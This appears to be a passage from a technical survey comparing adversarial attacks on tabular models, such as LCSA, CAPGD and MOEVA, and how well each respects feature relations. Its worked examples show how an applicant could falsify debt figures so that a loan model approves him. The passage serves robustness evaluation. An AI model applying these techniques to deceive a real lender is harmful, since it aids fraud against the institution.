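On three of the five datasets, Adv-VAE broke the rules more often than plain PGD, which has no model of the data. This fits Stoian and colleagues' finding that generated records often break the rules. These figures are for raw outputs, before any final correction, so they may understate how well CaFA does with its solver and CAPGD with its final check.

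LCSA (likelihood-constrained structural attack), Zhou and colleagues' own method, learns which features depend on which others. It trains ten models of the data, each of which contains a small neural network for every feature that predicts it from its "parents", the features it depends on. If the attack changes a parent, the change spreads to the features that depend on it. The change to feature j is

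r_j = ν_j + average of [g_j(altered parents) − g_j(original parents)]

where ν_j is a change that the attack chooses freely, g_j is the learned prediction, and the average is over the ten models. If a model has learned the sum of debts correctly, lowering the card debt by 6,000 euros automatically lowers the total by 6,000 euros.

This also helps the search. Suppose the bank's model uses only the total. An ordinary gradient attack would not change card debt, because card debt has no direct effect on the score. In LCSA, lowering card debt also lowers the total, so the gradient for card debt is no longer zero.

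None of this guarantees that the entries add up to the total. If the learned effect of card debt on the total is 0.9 instead of 1, the total falls by only 5,400 euros when it should fall by 6,000. The attack can also change the total separately through ν_j. LCSA penalises such departures and, as a last step, rejects any record whose likelihood under the learned models falls too far, but this limit allows small errors. If the models' predictions of the total are typically off by 1,000 euros, an application whose total differs from the prediction by 1,000 euros adds only half a point to the violation score.

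The distance limit can also break relations. Under an ℓ2 limit, LCSA shrinks all numerical changes by the same factor, so a total still equals the sum of its parts. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it clips each change separately. If both debts fall by the maximum permitted amount, the total should fall by twice that amount, but clipping prevents it. This may be why LCSA broke the rules more often under ℓ∞ on four of the five datasets.

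LCSA left models with the lowest robust accuracy in 45 of 50 settings. On web addresses under the ℓ2 limit, average robust accuracy was 10.0% against LCSA and 34.8% against CAPGD. The comparison favours LCSA because all attacks had to meet the likelihood limit, but only LCSA uses that limit in its search. MOEVA left one web-address model with a robust accuracy of 54.1% in this test, compared with 18.2% in the 2024 test without the limit.

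These success rates may include infeasible records. On the loan data, CAPGD succeeded on 71% of the records it attacked, and at least 49% of its raw outputs broke a written rule. At least a fifth of the attacked records must therefore be in both groups. Either Zhou and colleagues counted some infeasible records as successes, or they corrected the records before counting them.

An isolation forest flagged 10.3% of LCSA's successful loan records as anomalous, compared with 49.6% of CAPGD's. On the botnet data, it flagged 52.9% of LCSA's successful records.

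The team also used artificial data with known equations to test what happens when the learned dependencies are wrong. In one dataset, they reversed the direction of some dependencies, as if card debt depended on total debt. Robust accuracy stayed below 35%, so the attack still fooled the model. But its records departed increasingly from the true equations, with an average error of up to 9.2, compared with 0.08 when the attack used the dependencies it had learned. Zhou and colleagues present the low robust accuracy as a strength, but it also shows that the attack can still succeed when its model of the data is wrong, which is a problem for anyone who wants feasible records.

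### Correcting the record after the attack

The easiest way to add rules to an existing attack is to correct its final output. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) does this with attacks on a tree-based model that detects network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features. Like Cartella and colleagues' method, the correction rounds features that must be whole numbers and repairs one-hot groups, but it does so only after the attack has finished.

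Without the correction, HopSkipJump changed the model's prediction for 81.8% of 1,000 records, partly by putting values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain 0 or 1. With the correction, its success rate fell to 42.9%. Boundary's success rate fell further, from 68.8% to 9.4%, probably because the attack stops so close to the decision boundary that a small correction can reverse the result. A2PM, an attack that takes the distribution of tabular data into account from the start, changed 89.2% of the predictions.

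Silva and colleagues' software, AURORA, combines such results into a robustness score from 0 to 100, giving little weight to implausible records. With the uncorrected attacks, the model scored 73 in the worst case, which AURORA labels "robust". With A2PM and the corrected attacks, it scored 13, or "not robust". Discounting implausible records is not enough because, as the team warn, the model can look safe only because the attacks were unsuitable.

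AURORA penalises an invalid category only if the record has moved further than a threshold, and it does not check relations between features. For instance, it would accept a UDP connection that ended in a reset, although only TCP connections can be reset.

The attacks thus differ in which relations they enforce and in what can go wrong:

| Attack | Relations it sets exactly | Relations it only encourages | Effect of missing or wrong rules |
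|---|---|---|---|
| CAPGD | Equations that define a single column | Other written rules | A missing rule lets impossible records count as successes |
| MOEVA | None | All written rules | The same, and a rule that is too strict hides real attacks |
| CaFA | Mined rules, if the solver succeeds | None | Sparse data leave gaps, and coincidences can become rules |
| Adv-VAE | None | Learned patterns | Records look typical but break exact rules |
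| LCSA | None | Learned dependencies | Records become inconsistent while the attack still succeeds |
| Corrected HopSkipJump | None | None | Only types are correct |

### Feature weights within the permitted set

An attack could use the rules to define which records are permitted and use the feature weights to choose among them. This is LowProFool's ideal problem with the set of valid records defined explicitly.

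CAPGD would need only a small change. The attacker multiplies each column by its feature weight, takes the gradient steps and applies the distance limit in the rescaled table, then converts the record back to its original units for the repair. In the debt example, the weights are 0.6 for the mortgage, 0.1 for card debt and 0.6 for the total. Each step then lowers card debt 36 times as much as the mortgage, and the repair recomputes the total. The search ends with a mortgage of 99.8, card debt of 14.2 and a total of 114.0. These are the best false values that keep the total consistent, and their weighted norm is 3.65.

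Without weights, CAPGD reached 97, 17 and 114, with a weighted norm of 4.04. The weights therefore reduce the norm by only about 10%, because any consistent set of false values that gets the loan approved has to lower the heavily weighted total by 6. The weights would help more if the rules allowed the attacker more options.

MOEVA would be even easier to adapt, because the weighted norm could replace the distance it minimizes. This would also work for categorical features and tree-based models, where LowProFool's gradient is not useful.

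Computed columns complicate the choice of weights. If the bank's software calculates the total, the applicant's one lie about his card debt changes both columns, so the weighted norm counts it twice. Whether this is right depends on whether the loan officer checks the two figures separately.

Attacks that both respect relations between features and weight changes by feature importance appear to be untested. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* notes that its methods would work with other distance measures, but tests them only with the ordinary ℓ2 norm. Ben-Tov and colleagues compare ten attacks. Two of them, LowProFool and the method of Cartella and colleagues, weight changes by feature importance, but neither handles relations between features. CaFA comes closest, since it combines mined relations with a distance measure that adjusts for each column's scale, but that measure does not reflect which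 columns an expert would check.

The loan data from the 2024 test would be a good place to try it, though the weights might have little effect because there are few features to choose from. An applicant could change at most nine of the 28, since the lender controls the rest, and the relations between features restrict the choice further.
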